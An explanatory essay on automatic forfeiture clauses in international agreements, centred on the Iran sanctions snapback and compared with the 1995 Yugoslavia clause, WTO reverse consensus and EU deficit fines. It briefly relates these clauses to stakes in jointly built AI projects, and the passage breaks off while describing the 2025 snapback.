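# Automatic forfeiture in international agreements, from sanctions snapback to shared AI projects

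## What automatic forfeiture is and why states want it

Under automatic forfeiture, a state that breaks an agreement with other states loses something of value without anyone having to make a new decision to impose the loss. The best-known example comes from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions on the country in return for limits on its nuclear programme. On 28 August 2025, France, Germany and the United Kingdom notified the Council that Iran was not keeping to the deal. Thirty days later, six old sanctions resolutions came back into force, in what diplomats call a snapback, although any of the Council's five permanent members can ordinarily veto sanctions.

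The *stake* is what a party can lose under such a clause. For Iran it was relief from sanctions; elsewhere it may be a cash deposit, shares in a company, votes or access to computing power. The *owner* is the party that would lose the stake, here Iran. The *holder* is whoever controls the stake and could release, keep or seize it. For UN sanctions, that means the Security Council and, behind it, the governments that apply the sanctions at their ports and banks. Sometimes the owner is also the holder, as when a state promises to pay a fine from money still in its own treasury. The *trigger* is the event that starts the forfeiture, such as a notification (as in 2025), a missed payment or a measured breach. The *default* is what happens if nobody decides anything after that. In the Iran deal, the sanctions returned by default, so the Council would have had to vote to keep them off.

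States that built an advanced AI system together would also have stakes in it, in the form of money, votes and a share of the computers. The older clauses, written for sanctions and money, are the best available evidence on whether a partner that broke the project's rules would lose its stake regardless of what the state hosting the data centres wanted at the time.

### Why a threatened penalty may never come

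Most agreements leave punishment to the judgement of the injured parties. Everyone who fears a breach wants the threat of punishment to look certain beforehand. But once a breach has happened, the harm is done, and the injured parties still have to decide whether to punish the offender, which has its own drawbacks.

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the standard account of this problem in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which focused on threats that the threatening side does not want to carry out, either before the event or after it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he distinguished these more sharply from warnings. People commonly say that a householder "threatens" to call the police on a trespasser, but Schelling preferred to call this a warning, because the householder would do it gladly. Saying he will shoot the trespasser is a threat in Schelling's sense, because he would rather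 not do it. Penalties between states are often threats in this sense too, since sanctions hurt the imposing country's own exporters, and a joint project that expels a partner loses that partner's contribution.

Schelling observed that once such a threat has failed to deter, there is an interval before the punishment when *both* sides would like to call it off, because it can no longer prevent the breach. The would-be offender can foresee this, which weakens the threat from the start.

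In the interval, the punishing side may decide to trade the penalty for concessions. France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) say that in July 2025 they offered to postpone the snapback deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, returned to its inspection duties and dealt with its highly enriched uranium (E3, 2025). That may have been sensible diplomacy, but it also made the penalty negotiable. The punishing side may also hold back because punishment would hurt it too. Schelling gives the example of foreign aid, where cutting a recipient off entirely may be so painful for the donor that the recipient does not believe it will happen. Where punishment needs a joint decision, the offender's friends may vote against it, and at the Security Council a single permanent member can block it.

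Schelling's remedy is to give up the choice in advance. He wrote that a threat is most credible when it leaves "as little room as possible for judgment or discretion" in carrying it out. His example of too much discretion was the Economic Cooperation Administration, which ran the Marshall Plan. In 1950 it announced that it would give more aid to European countries with sound policies and less to the others. But it had not set the baseline amounts that it would raise or lower, and setting them would be a matter of judgement. Nobody could have checked afterwards whether a country had been rewarded or penalised, so the announcement had little credibility.

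However, to make the line between compliance and violation clear, the parties may have to attach the penalty to something they can observe instead of the thing they care about. In Schelling's example, the penalty is for carrying weapons rather than using them. A clause that nobody can stop will therefore also punish people who carry weapons but never meant to use them.

The opposite error is for the holder to seize the stake when nobody has broken the agreement, either by honest mistake or on a pretext because it wants the stake. A state about to hand over a stake has good reason to fear this as much as its partners fear leniency. Owners will allege a pretext whether or not there was one. The *Statement by the Foreign Ministry of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) called the snapback an illegal and unjustified misuse of the deal's mechanisms. A good clause should therefore make forfeiture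 certain after a breach and very unlikely without one.

### Hostages, and what they should be worth

Rulers faced the same difficulty long before treaties had voting rules, and they exchanged hostages to deal with it. Schelling thought the custom worth taking seriously when trust is missing and no court can enforce the bargain, which is the situation most states are in.

In *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, the sociologist Werner Raub (2009) sets out the logic as a game with three moves. First, the party whose honesty is in doubt decides whether to post a hostage, meaning anything it would hate to lose. The other party then decides whether to trust it. If it does, the first party either honours the trust or abuses it. Honesty is the better choice if the first party values the hostage more than the gain from cheating, and the other party trusts it because it can work this out too. The first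 party posts the hostage voluntarily, because otherwise there would be no deal.

Raub makes a strong assumption at this stage, that the owner loses the hostage if and only if it abuses trust. The argument depends largely on this, but nothing obliges real holders to act that way. The assumption fails in a twelfth-century English story that Friedman retells in *The Hostage Problem*. John Marshal gave King Stephen his young son as a pledge during a siege and then broke his word. The father did not value the boy enough for the threat to restrain him, and the king would not kill a child.

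The first of these defects is hard to spot beforehand. Schelling remarked that a king who sends his daughter to an enemy's court as a hostage may still fail to reassure the enemy, who cannot be sure that the king cares about her. One advantage of using money as the stake is that its value is publicly known, which avoids this doubt.

An owner would agree to automatic forfeiture because posting an asset as a hostage gets it better terms. Oliver Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, distinguished the threats that rivals make to gain an advantage from the commitments that partners make to support an exchange, and used hostages for the latter. Schelling had made a similar point about companies' legal "right" to be sued, which sounds like a burden but allows them to borrow, since nobody would lend to a company without it.

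How much better the terms are depends on what the stake is worth to the *holder*, and here the theory has conflicting implications. In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, Williamson (1985) models a supplier who must buy equipment that has no other use before knowing whether the customer will confirm an order. To illustrate his formulas, suppose the equipment costs 10 dollars and making the product costs another 20. The product is equally likely to turn out to be worth any amount from 0 to 100 dollars to the customer.

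If the customer can cancel for free, the supplier needs a price of about 35.50 dollars to break even, and the customer gains 20.80 dollars on average. If the customer posts a 10-dollar bond that goes to the supplier on cancellation, the break-even price drops to 30 dollars and the customer's average gain rises to 22 dollars. If the customer forfeits the bond but nobody receives it, the price is about 33 dollars and the customer gains only 19.70 dollars on average, less than with no bond. Cancellations in this example come from bad luck in the market, not cheating, so the customer can lose the bond through bad luck, which is expensive when the money compensates nobody.

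So far this favours a stake that the holder values. Williamson hesitates because such a holder has a motive to bring the forfeiture about. A supplier might withhold information or work grudgingly until the customer gives up, then keep the bond, and proving this is slow and costly. Or it might claim to have bought equipment that it never bought. Williamson gives the example of a king who loves two daughters equally and has to send one as a hostage. The king does better to send the plainer one, because losing her would hurt him just as much and her captor has less reason to invent an excuse for keeping her.

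That is the usual argument for a stake that its owner values highly and its holder has little use for. But such a stake also weakens deterrence, which the story of the princess leaves out. A holder with nothing to gain from the stake has no motive to seize it wrongly, but also no material motive to seize it when it should. Sanctions relief is a stake of this kind, because governments that restore sanctions get no money from Iran and lose some trade. The clause itself then has to make up for the missing motive. A cash deposit or a share of computing power creates the opposite problem. The holder could use it at once and might seize it on a pretext, so the owner will want somebody else to decide whether a breach took place.

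### Five points of discretion

A forfeiture has five points at which somebody may be free to choose. Somebody has to find that a breach occurred, somebody has to invoke the clause, somebody may have a chance to stop the forfeiture, somebody has to carry it out, and somebody may later restore the stake. Forfeiting a rental deposit involves all five. Suppose a tenant moves out and leaves a scratch on the floor. In one case, the landlord holds the deposit. In another, an independent deposit company holds it and an arbitrator handles disputes.

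| Point of discretion | The landlord holds the deposit | A deposit company holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the breach | The landlord decides whether the scratch counts as damage | The landlord alleges damage; the arbitrator decides if the tenant disagrees |
| Invoking the clause | The landlord claims the money or lets the matter pass | The same |
| Stopping it | Only the landlord can relent | The landlord can withdraw the claim, and the tenant can freeze the money by objecting |
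| Carrying it out | The landlord keeps the cash already in hand | The company pays whichever side its rules favour |
| Restoring the stake | The landlord repays, if the tenant or a court insists | The same, once the company has paid the landlord |

Having a deposit company hold the money protects the tenant against a greedy landlord, but it doesn't make a lenient landlord claim the money. It also lets the contract set what happens if nobody acts. If the landlord holds the deposit, it stays with the landlord by default. If a company holds it, the contract can return the money to the tenant after a month without a claim, or keep it frozen until both sides sign. The choice of rule greatly affects each side's position in a dispute.

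An outsider who holds the money still has discretion. Schelling imagined a house buyer who tries to limit what he can pay by betting a third party 5,000 dollars that he will not pay more than 16,000 for a house that is worth 20,000 to him. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. The seller must now bargain with the third party, so the bet helps the buyer only if the third party is harder to reach than the buyer or has less reason to give way. The same test applies to a deposit company or an international body that holds a state's money.

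When people call a penalty automatic, they usually mean that someone has removed discretion at one or two of the five points. Schelling gives the example of police forces that issued numbered traffic tickets nobody could erase. An officer who wrote down the licence number before speaking to the driver could no longer give in to threats, but still chose which cars to stop. Schelling also cites Yale, where an instructor could not change a course grade after recording it. This removed discretion at the last point, but the marking was as subjective as before.

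Fully automatic forfeiture exists, but it tends to work without a contract clause. Raub compares two ways for an employee to reassure an employer who is about to pay for training. The employee can sign a contract to repay some of the cost if they leave early, but the employer must then notice the departure, claim the money and perhaps sue. Or the employee can buy a house near the office. If they then leave for a distant job, they must pay to move again, and no one has to decide to impose that expense.

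The Iran clause is closer to the traffic ticket. It removed discretion at the third point, because no member of the Council could block the process, according to the Arms Control Association's *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran*. Finding the breach and invoking the clause remained political choices. The E3 judged that Iran had been over the deal's limits since 2019, but they invoked the snapback only in August 2025. Lifting the sanctions again would take a new resolution, which could be vetoed. Carrying out the sanctions was only partly automatic. The old resolutions took effect again at a fixed hour, but governments had to write the restrictions back into their own rules, and the UN experts who monitor compliance needed a mandate. On 17 September 2026 a proposal to extend that mandate won 11 votes, but Russia and China vetoed it, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia,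 China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). i24NEWS's *Russia and China block the extension of sanctions monitoring against Iran* (2026) noted that the sanctions themselves stayed in force.

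## Voting rules that make the penalty the default

Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, a sanctions resolution needs nine votes from the fifteen-member Security Council and fails if any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) votes against it. The Iran deal kept this rule but had the Council vote on whether to continue without sanctions, rather than on whether to impose them, so a veto brings sanctions back instead of preventing them. Under a *reverse veto* like this one, the penalty takes effect unless a vote stops it, and any single veto-holder can block that vote.

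### Sixty-five days from complaint to sanctions

The clause is in paragraphs 11 to 13 of UN Security Council *Resolution 2231* (2015), which endorsed the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. Paragraph 36 of the deal adds earlier steps meant to settle a complaint before it reaches the Council. A complaint that uses the full time at every step takes 65 days.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
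| 0 | A participant complains to the Joint Commission, where Iran, the six powers and the EU each have a seat |
| 15 | If the complaint is still open, any participant may refer it to the foreign ministers. Either side of the dispute may also ask for an opinion from a three-member Advisory Board |
| 30 | The ministers and the Board run out of time. The Joint Commission has up to five more days to consider the Board's opinion |
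| 35 | The complaining state, if still dissatisfied, may notify the Security Council |
| 45 | If no Council member has put forward a draft resolution to continue the sanctions relief, the Council's president must do so |
| 65 | Last day for the vote. If the Council has not adopted the draft by midnight GMT, six sanctions resolutions from 2006 to 2010 apply again |

The Joint Commission and the ministers could each extend their fifteen-day deadline, but only by consensus, so the accused party could not stall on its own. Its allies could not stall at the Council either, because if a friendly president refused to put forward a draft resolution to continue the relief, none would pass and the sanctions would return on schedule.

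None of these steps produces a binding finding that anyone has broken the deal. The Advisory Board, which has one member appointed by each side and one independent member, gives only a non-binding opinion. A state may notify the Council of any issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance", and "significant" is undefined. The resolution only encourages the participants to go through the earlier steps, although under paragraph 37 of the deal, the notifying state is expected to describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust them.

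The next table compares the Council's ordinary procedure with the Iran clause.

| How the Council votes on the draft | Ordinary procedure: draft to impose sanctions | Iran clause: draft to continue relief |
|---|---|---|
| 15 in favour | Sanctions | Relief continues |
| 14 in favour, one permanent member against | No sanctions | Sanctions return |
| 9 in favour, 6 abstaining | Sanctions | Relief continues |
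| 8 in favour, 7 abstaining | No sanctions | Sanctions return |
| No vote takes place | No sanctions | Sanctions return |

Suppose France notifies the Council and Russia wants to protect Iran. Even if Russia and the other thirteen members vote for the draft, France can defeat it by voting against it. If Russia vetoes the draft, the sanctions also return. Russia could propose another resolution, because paragraph 12 restores the sanctions "unless the Security Council decides otherwise", but France can veto that too.

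More countries can start the process than can finish it alone. Germany, for example, took part in the deal but has no veto. If only Germany had notified the Council, the relief would have continued unless a permanent member voted against the draft or at least seven members declined to support it.

Under paragraph 13, the notifying state can also stop the process by itself and keep the relief in place by telling the Council within the thirty days that the issue has been resolved. The thirty days are therefore both a bargaining period and a cure period (time for the accused party to put things right), and the notifying state decides whether the cure is good enough.

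Paragraph 14 gives companies less protection than it seems to. Restored sanctions do not apply retroactively to contracts signed earlier, but carrying out such a contract must also be consistent with the old resolutions. A firm is therefore safe for business it has already done, but can't count on finishing a contract for something the old sanctions prohibited.

### A clause with an expiry date

Iran accepted this threat only for a fixed period. Under paragraph 8, all of Resolution 2231 would expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal's Adoption Day, which came ninety days after the Council endorsed the deal. Snapback could then no longer restore the old sanctions, and the Council would take Iran's nuclear programme off its agenda.

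However, under paragraphs 9 and 12, the expiry date no longer applies if the sanctions return before it. Iran would then lose both the relief and the promised end of the whole matter, and the restored sanctions would have no end date. A permanent member that had taken part in the deal could thus, on its own, restore the sanctions and then keep them in place by vetoing any resolution to lift them.

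A fixed expiry date also puts pressure on the accusers. A state that wanted the sanctions restored had to notify the Council at least thirty days before the expiry, by about mid-September 2025. If it began with a new complaint and used the full 35 days of earlier steps, it had to start by about mid-August. In Just Security's *What You Need to Know About Iran Sanctions Snap Back*, Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association said that if the E3 did not act, the mechanism would expire and new Council pressure on Iran would then be unlikely. Davenport thought a six-month extension would be better, but the Council would have had to pass a resolution to grant one. Russia or China could have vetoed that resolution, although neither could veto the return of sanctions.

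The clause also worked only against Iran. Iran could complain too, and it had a separate route for complaints about sanctions relief, in which a working group had thirty days before the Joint Commission took over. But if Iran took its complaint to the Security Council, the likely result was the return of sanctions on Iran. Andrea Berger pointed this out in *Explaining UN 'Snapback' in the Iran Deal*, published by RUSI, a British defence institute, in July 2015, just before the Council voted. Berger expected Iran to leave the deal rather than go to the Council.

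An Iranian walkout might also have left the other side unable to use the clause, because under the deal only the original complainant could take a dispute to the Council. Berger advised the other powers to file their own complaint alongside any Iranian one. The adopted resolution eased the problem by accepting a notification from any "JCPOA participant State", whether or not it had begun the dispute. But the drafters did not settle whether a state that had left the deal was still a participant, and this became an obstacle when the United States tried to use the clause in 2020.

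Paragraph 16 of the same resolution reversed the vote in Iran's favour. Iran needed permission to buy certain nuclear-related goods. Once the Joint Commission had recommended a purchase, the purchase counted as approved unless the Council adopted a resolution rejecting it within five working days. A permanent member could therefore protect the sale by vetoing that resolution.

### Who wanted the clause

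Two months before the deal, The Moscow Times' *U.S. Aims to Make Iran Nuclear Deal Immune to Russian, Chinese Veto* (2015) reported that Western governments expected Russia and China to veto any attempt to restore UN sanctions once the Security Council had eased them. The two countries had recently vetoed a series of resolutions on Syria. Samantha Power, the US ambassador to the UN, wanted a method that needed neither their support nor a vote. Russia, China and Iran wanted to be certain that Washington could not force a snapback alone if the Republicans won the 2016 presidential election.

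The agreed clause dealt fully with the Western fear but hardly at all with the other one. In a 2020 commentary for Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, Richard Nephew, the lead sanctions expert on the American negotiating team, wrote that the veto was "enlisted rather than sidestepped". Nobody in the talks was entirely comfortable with this arrangement, largely because it let one member override all the others. Writing just after the United States had tried to restore the sanctions despite having left the deal in 2018, Nephew admitted that the sceptics had been right.

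Despite these doubts, the Council unanimously adopted the resolution containing the clause, a United States draft, on 20 July 2015. According to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), the Russian ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, spoke of "reliable filters" for resolving disagreements. He may have meant the 35 days of talks, which could stop a complaint only if the complainant agreed to drop it.

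In October 2025, a few weeks after the E3 had used the clause, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, and Mohammad Javad Zarif, Iran's foreign minister during the talks, argued publicly over who had devised it. Iran International's *Russia seeks to keep Iran at odds with the world* (2025) reported both accounts. Lavrov called the clause a "legal trap" and largely Zarif's creation. He said that Zarif and John Kerry, then US secretary of state, had made the final decision and that the other participants, including Russia, were observers. Zarif replied that the clause had replaced a much worse plan from Lavrov and the French, and that it was meant to stop any single country from using its veto to block or extend sanctions.

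Both men had reasons to disown the clause by then, since hardliners in Iran blamed Zarif for it and Russia had failed to prevent its use. Zarif's description of its purpose is at best half right, because the clause let a single country bring the sanctions back while preventing any single country from blocking them. Lavrov's portrayal of Russia as an observer is hard to reconcile with its vote for Resolution 2231, an ordinary resolution that Russia could have vetoed.

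### Yugoslavia, 1995: an official pulls the trigger

The Security Council had written a clause similar to the Iran one twenty years earlier, though Just Security described the Iran clause as the first of its kind. On 22 November 1995, the day after the parties to the Bosnian war initialled a peace agreement at Dayton, Ohio, the Council passed Resolution 1022, which suspended the trade embargo and other sanctions it had placed on the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia (Serbia and Montenegro) during the war.

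Two officials could end the suspension: the High Representative, who was the civilian overseeing the peace agreement, and the commander of the NATO-led force in Bosnia. If either informed the Council that Yugoslavia or the Bosnian Serb authorities were failing significantly to meet their obligations, the sanctions would return on the fifth day after the Council received the report, unless the Council decided otherwise. Keeping them off required an ordinary resolution, so here too one permanent member could have made sure they came back.

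Yugoslavia could therefore lose its sanctions relief because of what the Bosnian Serbs did. This gave Belgrade a strong reason to restrain its allies, but the government could also be penalized for actions it might not control.

A pretext was less likely than under the Iran clause, because neither the High Representative nor the commander stood to gain from the embargo as a rival state might. But their reports had to pass through the "appropriate political authorities", which gave governments a chance to hold one back. The clause was also short-lived, because the Council was to end the sanctions for good ten days after Bosnia's first post-war elections, provided that Bosnian Serb forces had stayed behind the agreed lines. Bosnia voted in September 1996, the Council lifted the sanctions on 1 October, and nobody used the clause. It may have deterred a breach, or Yugoslavia may have had no wish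 to commit one.

### Reverse consensus at the World Trade Organization

Trade law had changed its default at about the same time, and governments have used the trade version far more often. Before 1995, when a panel of trade experts found that a country had broken the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the ruling took effect only if every member government accepted it, so the losing country could block it.

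The World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced this with *reverse consensus*, under which a decision passes unless every member opposes it. Since the winner is a member and has no reason to oppose its own victory, the decision passes in practice every time. The rule, set out in the WTO's Dispute Settlement Understanding, applies at four stages:

- A complaining government that asks for a panel gets one, at the latest, at the second meeting that considers the request.
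- The members adopt the panel's report within sixty days of its circulation, unless one side appeals.
- If there is an appeal, they adopt the appeal report within thirty days of its circulation.
- If the loser still does not comply after a reasonable period, and the two sides cannot agree on compensation, the members authorise the winner to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's goods.

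If the loser disputes the amount of the retaliation, arbitrators set it at a level equal to the harm. The stake is the loser's access to the winner's market, which the winner holds. Reverse consensus removes the loser's power to block the retaliation, but it gives the winner no new reason to retaliate, and the authorisation does not oblige it to. Higher tariffs also hurt the winner's own importers, so a government that has won every stage may still prefer to settle.

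The system broke down at the appeal stage. The WTO's Appellate Body had seven seats and needed three members to hear a case. Governments filled vacant seats by ordinary consensus, so any one government could block an appointment. From 2017 the United States blocked every appointment, complaining that the body had exceeded its powers and missed its deadlines. In December 2019 two of the last three members finished their terms, leaving too few to hear appeals.

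The members cannot adopt a panel report while an appeal against it is pending. Because there is nobody to hear appeals, a losing government can block a report indefinitely by filing one. Lawyers call this an appeal "into the void". Indonesia filed such an appeal in December 2022, after a panel ruled for the European Union and against Indonesia's ban on exporting nickel ore. Losing governments have therefore regained the power to block reports that the 1995 reform took away, even though the reverse-consensus rule has not changed.

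Because the WTO's Appellate Body can no longer hear cases, the EU and a group of other members agreed in 2020 to send appeals among themselves to arbitrators. This works only for countries that join. In 2021 the EU passed a law allowing it to retaliate against a country that appeals to the defunct body and refuses arbitration. That restores a penalty, but the EU now decides for itself when to impose it.

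The restored Iran sanctions have a similar weakness in their panel of experts, whose mandate Russia and China vetoed. Nephew had predicted in the 2020 Center on Global Energy Policy commentary that staffing a panel would prove impossible without support for the snapback. When an automatic penalty depends on a body, that body's appointments and funding need to be as secure as the penalty itself.

### EU budget fines and the power to propose zero

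The European Union tried a milder version of this reversal on its own members. EU rules limit budget deficits to 3% of national income, and governments that exceed the limit for too long can be fined. For years, the other member governments had to vote for each step towards a fine. In November 2003, the finance ministers declined to take the next step against France and Germany, which were both over the limit. Each minister knew that a harsh vote might one day set a precedent for their own country.

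After the euro area's debt crisis, the EU adopted a regulation on budget enforcement (Regulation 1173/2011) that used *reverse qualified majority voting*. A qualified majority is a weighted majority that takes account of both the number of governments and their populations. The procedure for a fine ran as follows:

1. The finance ministers decided that a euro-area country had not taken effective action to reduce its deficit.
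2. Within twenty days, the European Commission, the EU's executive, recommended a fine of 0.2% of the country's annual national output.
3. The fine took effect unless, within ten days, a qualified majority of the other euro-area governments voted to reject or change it.

To escape the fine, the accused country needed a broad coalition of governments to form within ten days, and a few allies were not enough. Unlike a permanent member of the UN Security Council, which can insist on UN sanctions, a single hostile government could not insist on the fine.

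The regulation also let the Commission recommend a smaller fine or none if the country submitted a reasoned request or if economic circumstances were exceptional. In July 2016 the ministers found that Spain and Portugal had failed to take effective action. Fines at the full rate would have been about 2.2 billion euros for Spain and 360 million for Portugal. Both countries submitted requests, and on 27 July the Commission recommended cancelling the fines. In August the member governments let the recommendation stand.

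As designed, the reformed voting rule made it hard for ministers to overturn whatever the Commission recommended. This limited ministers' ability to be lenient, but it also protected the Commission's decision to recommend a penalty of zero. Governments that wanted the two countries to pay would have needed a qualified majority to overturn the cancellation.

The decision was defensible, since Spain and Portugal were recovering from deep recessions and a fine would have made their deficits larger. But the same argument applies to nearly every country the rule could cover. A country usually runs a large deficit because it is short of money, so the penalty was hardest to justify in the cases the EU had created it for.

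### Who may start it, who may stop it, and for how long

The four arrangements answer the same questions differently.

| | Iran | Yugoslavia | WTO retaliation | EU fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may invoke it | Any state in the deal | The High Representative or the force commander | The government that won the case | The Commission, after a finding by the ministers |
| Who may stop it | The notifying state, or the Council by resolution | The Council by resolution | All members together, including the winner | A qualified majority of governments, or the Commission |
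| Fewest votes that keep the penalty alive | One permanent member | One permanent member | One, the winner | Enough governments to deny a qualified majority |
| How long the power lasts | Ten years | Until shortly after the first elections | No end date | No end date |

The balance between excessive leniency and punishment without a breach depends most on how many votes are needed to keep the penalty in place. As a hypothetical example, suppose five governments decide separately whether to support a penalty. After a real breach, each has a 60% chance of supporting it, because some are friends of the offender or fear the consequences. After a false alarm, each has a 10% chance of supporting it, through error or self-interest.

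If all five must agree, as when each has an ordinary veto, the penalty follows a real breach only 8% of the time (0.6 to the fifth power) and almost never follows a false alarm. If three of the five are enough, it follows 68% of real breaches and just under 1% of false alarms. If one is enough, as with a reverse veto, it follows 99% of real breaches but also 41% of false alarms.

In practice, allied governments tend to agree, so a reverse veto is less certain to punish a breach than the example suggests, but also less likely to penalize a partner wrongly. The trade-off still runs in the same direction. On these numbers, majority voting looks better than either kind of veto for partners who fear wrongful forfeiture about as much as leniency. A reverse veto makes sense if an unpunished breach would be much worse than a mistaken penalty, which is how Western governments saw the risk of an Iranian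 bomb.

Partners can also reduce false alarms by choosing who may invoke the clause. The victim of a breach has a good reason to act, but it may act on a pretext or give up the penalty in exchange for something else. An official has less reason to do either, but may feel little urgency and may answer to governments that have those reasons. The EU involved both by requiring a finding from the ministers and then a recommendation from the Commission, so Spain and Portugal could escape the penalty at either step.

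An expiry date makes a severe clause easier to accept. But it gives the party facing the penalty a reason to comply only until that date, and it may push the other side to use the clause early for fear of losing it. WTO rules avoid these problems by having no end date. Every government at the WTO expects to be a complainant in some cases and a defendant in others, so each has a reason to keep the rules. Iran had no such reason, because it could only be the defendant at the Security Council.

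### Whether states would agree to it again

In a commentary for the Center on Global Energy Policy, Nephew thought that after the American attempt of 2020 it would be "practically impossible" to persuade Council members to give up their veto rights again, however attractive the deal. American negotiators had hoped to use a snapback in a future agreement with North Korea. Without one, a president could not promise a sceptical Congress that cheating would bring a swift UN response, and such agreements would be harder to reach.

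In paragraph 27 of Resolution 2231, the Council decided that the deal's provisions should not count as precedents for any other state. Still, the Council has accepted a reverse veto twice, in 1995 and 2015, and both times the doubtful members got an end to sanctions they disliked in return. A permanent member that agrees to such a clause also gives up only its power to protect one country on one subject, usually for a limited time, and keeps its veto over everything else.

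A new agreement with Iran would be the best test of the forecast. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum on 17 June 2026 to end more than three months of war, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*. In paragraph 7, as printed in Semafor's *Read the US-Iran deal*, the United States committed to ending all sanctions on Iran, including the Security Council's, on a schedule to be agreed. But only the Council can lift its restored sanctions, as Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal* (2026) explained.

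The *Memorandum of Understanding between the US and Iran* provides for a binding Council resolution to approve the final agreement and a mechanism to oversee implementation, but the paragraph on that mechanism contains no voting rule. France, Britain or the United States could therefore demand a new snapback as a condition of lifting the old sanctions, and Russia or China could veto a resolution that contained one.

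Russia and China have less reason to accept such a clause now than in 2015. Everyone then agreed that the UN sanctions were in force, so accepting the clause was the way to remove them. Both governments now maintain that the sanctions ended permanently in October 2025, and Arab News quoted an International Crisis Group analyst as saying that the two countries may keep trading with Iran regardless. They would be giving up a veto in exchange for the removal of sanctions they already consider void. This supports Nephew's forecast, though Nephew did not give this reason.

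The proposals for Ukraine avoid the UN Security Council. Russia would veto any UN sanctions on itself, so the existing ones were imposed by individual governments and the EU. The American draft in Axios' *Trump's full 28-point Ukraine-Russia peace plan* (2025) would lift them in stages. If Russia invaded Ukraine again, "all global sanctions" would be reinstated and Russia would lose its other benefits under the deal, including recognition of the territory it had gained. The draft does not specify who would restore the sanctions, and it includes no vote that could block them. A Peace Council chaired by President Trump would monitor and guarantee the agreement, which leaves much to his discretion.

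A later version, the American-Ukrainian framework of December 2025, kept a clause on global sanctions in case of invasion and added satellite surveillance of the front line, according to the Commonwealth Institute's *A Selection of 2025 Official Ukraine War Ceasefire and Peace Proposals*. The satellites would help establish that an invasion had happened, but each government would still have to reimpose its own sanctions.

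A single country can make the penalty the default fairly easily, since its parliament can write the return of sanctions into the law that lifts them, but it may prefer not to. In December 2025, the US Congress repealed the Caesar Act, a 2019 sanctions law against Syria. It required regular reports on the new Syrian government's conduct but left any new sanctions to the president's judgement, so Syria keeps the relief by default.

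The EU has a harder task because its 27 governments decide on sanctions unanimously. Its economic sanctions on Russia lapse on a set date unless every government agrees to renew them. One version, quoted in the International Center for Ukrainian Victory's *EU sanctions legal nature and discretion over their duration and renewal*, applied until 31 July 2025. The advocacy group complains that this allows blackmail, since one government can threaten to let the sanctions lapse. In December 2026, The New Voice of Ukraine's *Europe agrees on framework to ease sanctions on Russia* relayed a Politico report that officials in Brussels were drafting a new regime with a power to reimpose sanctions immediately after any violation of a peace deal.

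The effect of that power depends on how the officials word it. If the EU repealed its sanctions and needed a unanimous vote to bring them back, one government sympathetic to Russia could block them. The EU could instead suspend the sanctions for six months at a time and require unanimity to renew the suspension. Any one government could then restore the sanctions by refusing to renew it. That would be a reverse veto like the one in the Iran clause, and it would need no vote from Russia or China.

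But Russia would still have to sign the peace agreement. CEPA's *Putin's Sanctions Demands Doomed to Disappointment* says Moscow wants permanent relief. The PILPG's *Ukraine Drafting Notes*, written by lawyers who advise on peace negotiations, warn that automatic reimposition could make Russia hesitate to agree. Relief that any one of 27 governments could end is worth less to Russia than relief that only a majority could end, so Russia would presumably offer less for it.

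## The Iran snapback in use, 2020 to 2026

Governments have tried to use the Iran clause twice. The United States notified the Security Council in August 2020, and the sanctions did not return. The E3 did the same in August 2025, and most Council members now treat the sanctions as restored, though Russia and China do not. Resolution 2231 had the same wording both times, so the outcomes differed because of how other governments and UN officials reacted.

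### The American attempt of 2020

President Trump took the United States out of the nuclear deal in May 2018. *What You Should Know about "Snapback"*, a critical memorandum by two former US ambassadors, Pickering and Luers, collects official American statements confirming the withdrawal. The White House announced that Trump was "terminating" American participation. John Bolton, then national security adviser, told reporters that the government was not using Resolution 2231 "because we're out of the deal".

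Two years later the administration wanted to use the snapback after all. A UN ban on selling conventional arms to Iran was due to end in October 2020, and on 14 August the Council rejected an American resolution to extend it. On 20 August Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, notified the Council of significant non-performance by Iran and said the old sanctions would return in thirty days.

Only a "JCPOA participant State" may send such a notification. State Department lawyers argued that the United States was still one, because the resolution had fixed the term's meaning in 2015 and nothing Washington did later could change it. They also argued that the resolution was separate from the deal, so leaving the deal did not affect American rights under the resolution. Pickering and Luers replied that the two texts depend on each other, since the whole deal is an annex to the resolution, and that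 a state cannot drop its obligations under an agreement while keeping its rights. They added that the United States had skipped the dispute steps. Russia made the same argument against the E3 five years later.

Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members opposed the American move, and only the Dominican Republic supported it. The E3 had opened their own dispute with Iran that January and agreed that it had exceeded the deal's limits. But they refused to support the notification, arguing that the United States had stopped being a participant when it left the deal.

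The thirteen Council members that rejected the US notification did not hold a vote on continuing the sanctions relief. The United States would have vetoed the resolution, and holding a vote would have meant conceding that the notification was valid. Indonesia, which had the Council presidency in August, announced that it could take no further action because the members disagreed. On 19 September, the United States declared that the sanctions were back because thirty days had passed without a resolution. Hardly any other government changed what it was doing, the UN Secretariat did not reissue the sanctions list, and the Biden administration withdrew the notification in February 2021.

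The snapback clause was meant to work even if fourteen Security Council members objected, but it failed when thirteen did. Its drafters had made sure that no vote could stop a determined permanent member from restoring sanctions on Iran, but they had not named anyone to decide whether a notification was valid. That left the decision to other governments and UN officials, who could reject a notification by ignoring it.

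### Thirty days in 2025

In June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, found Iran in breach of its inspection duties. Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites later that month, and Iran suspended its cooperation with the inspectors. The E3 warned that they would use the snapback by the end of August. They chose that deadline so that the process would end before Russia took over the Security Council presidency in October, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025), a briefing by an independent group that follows the Council.

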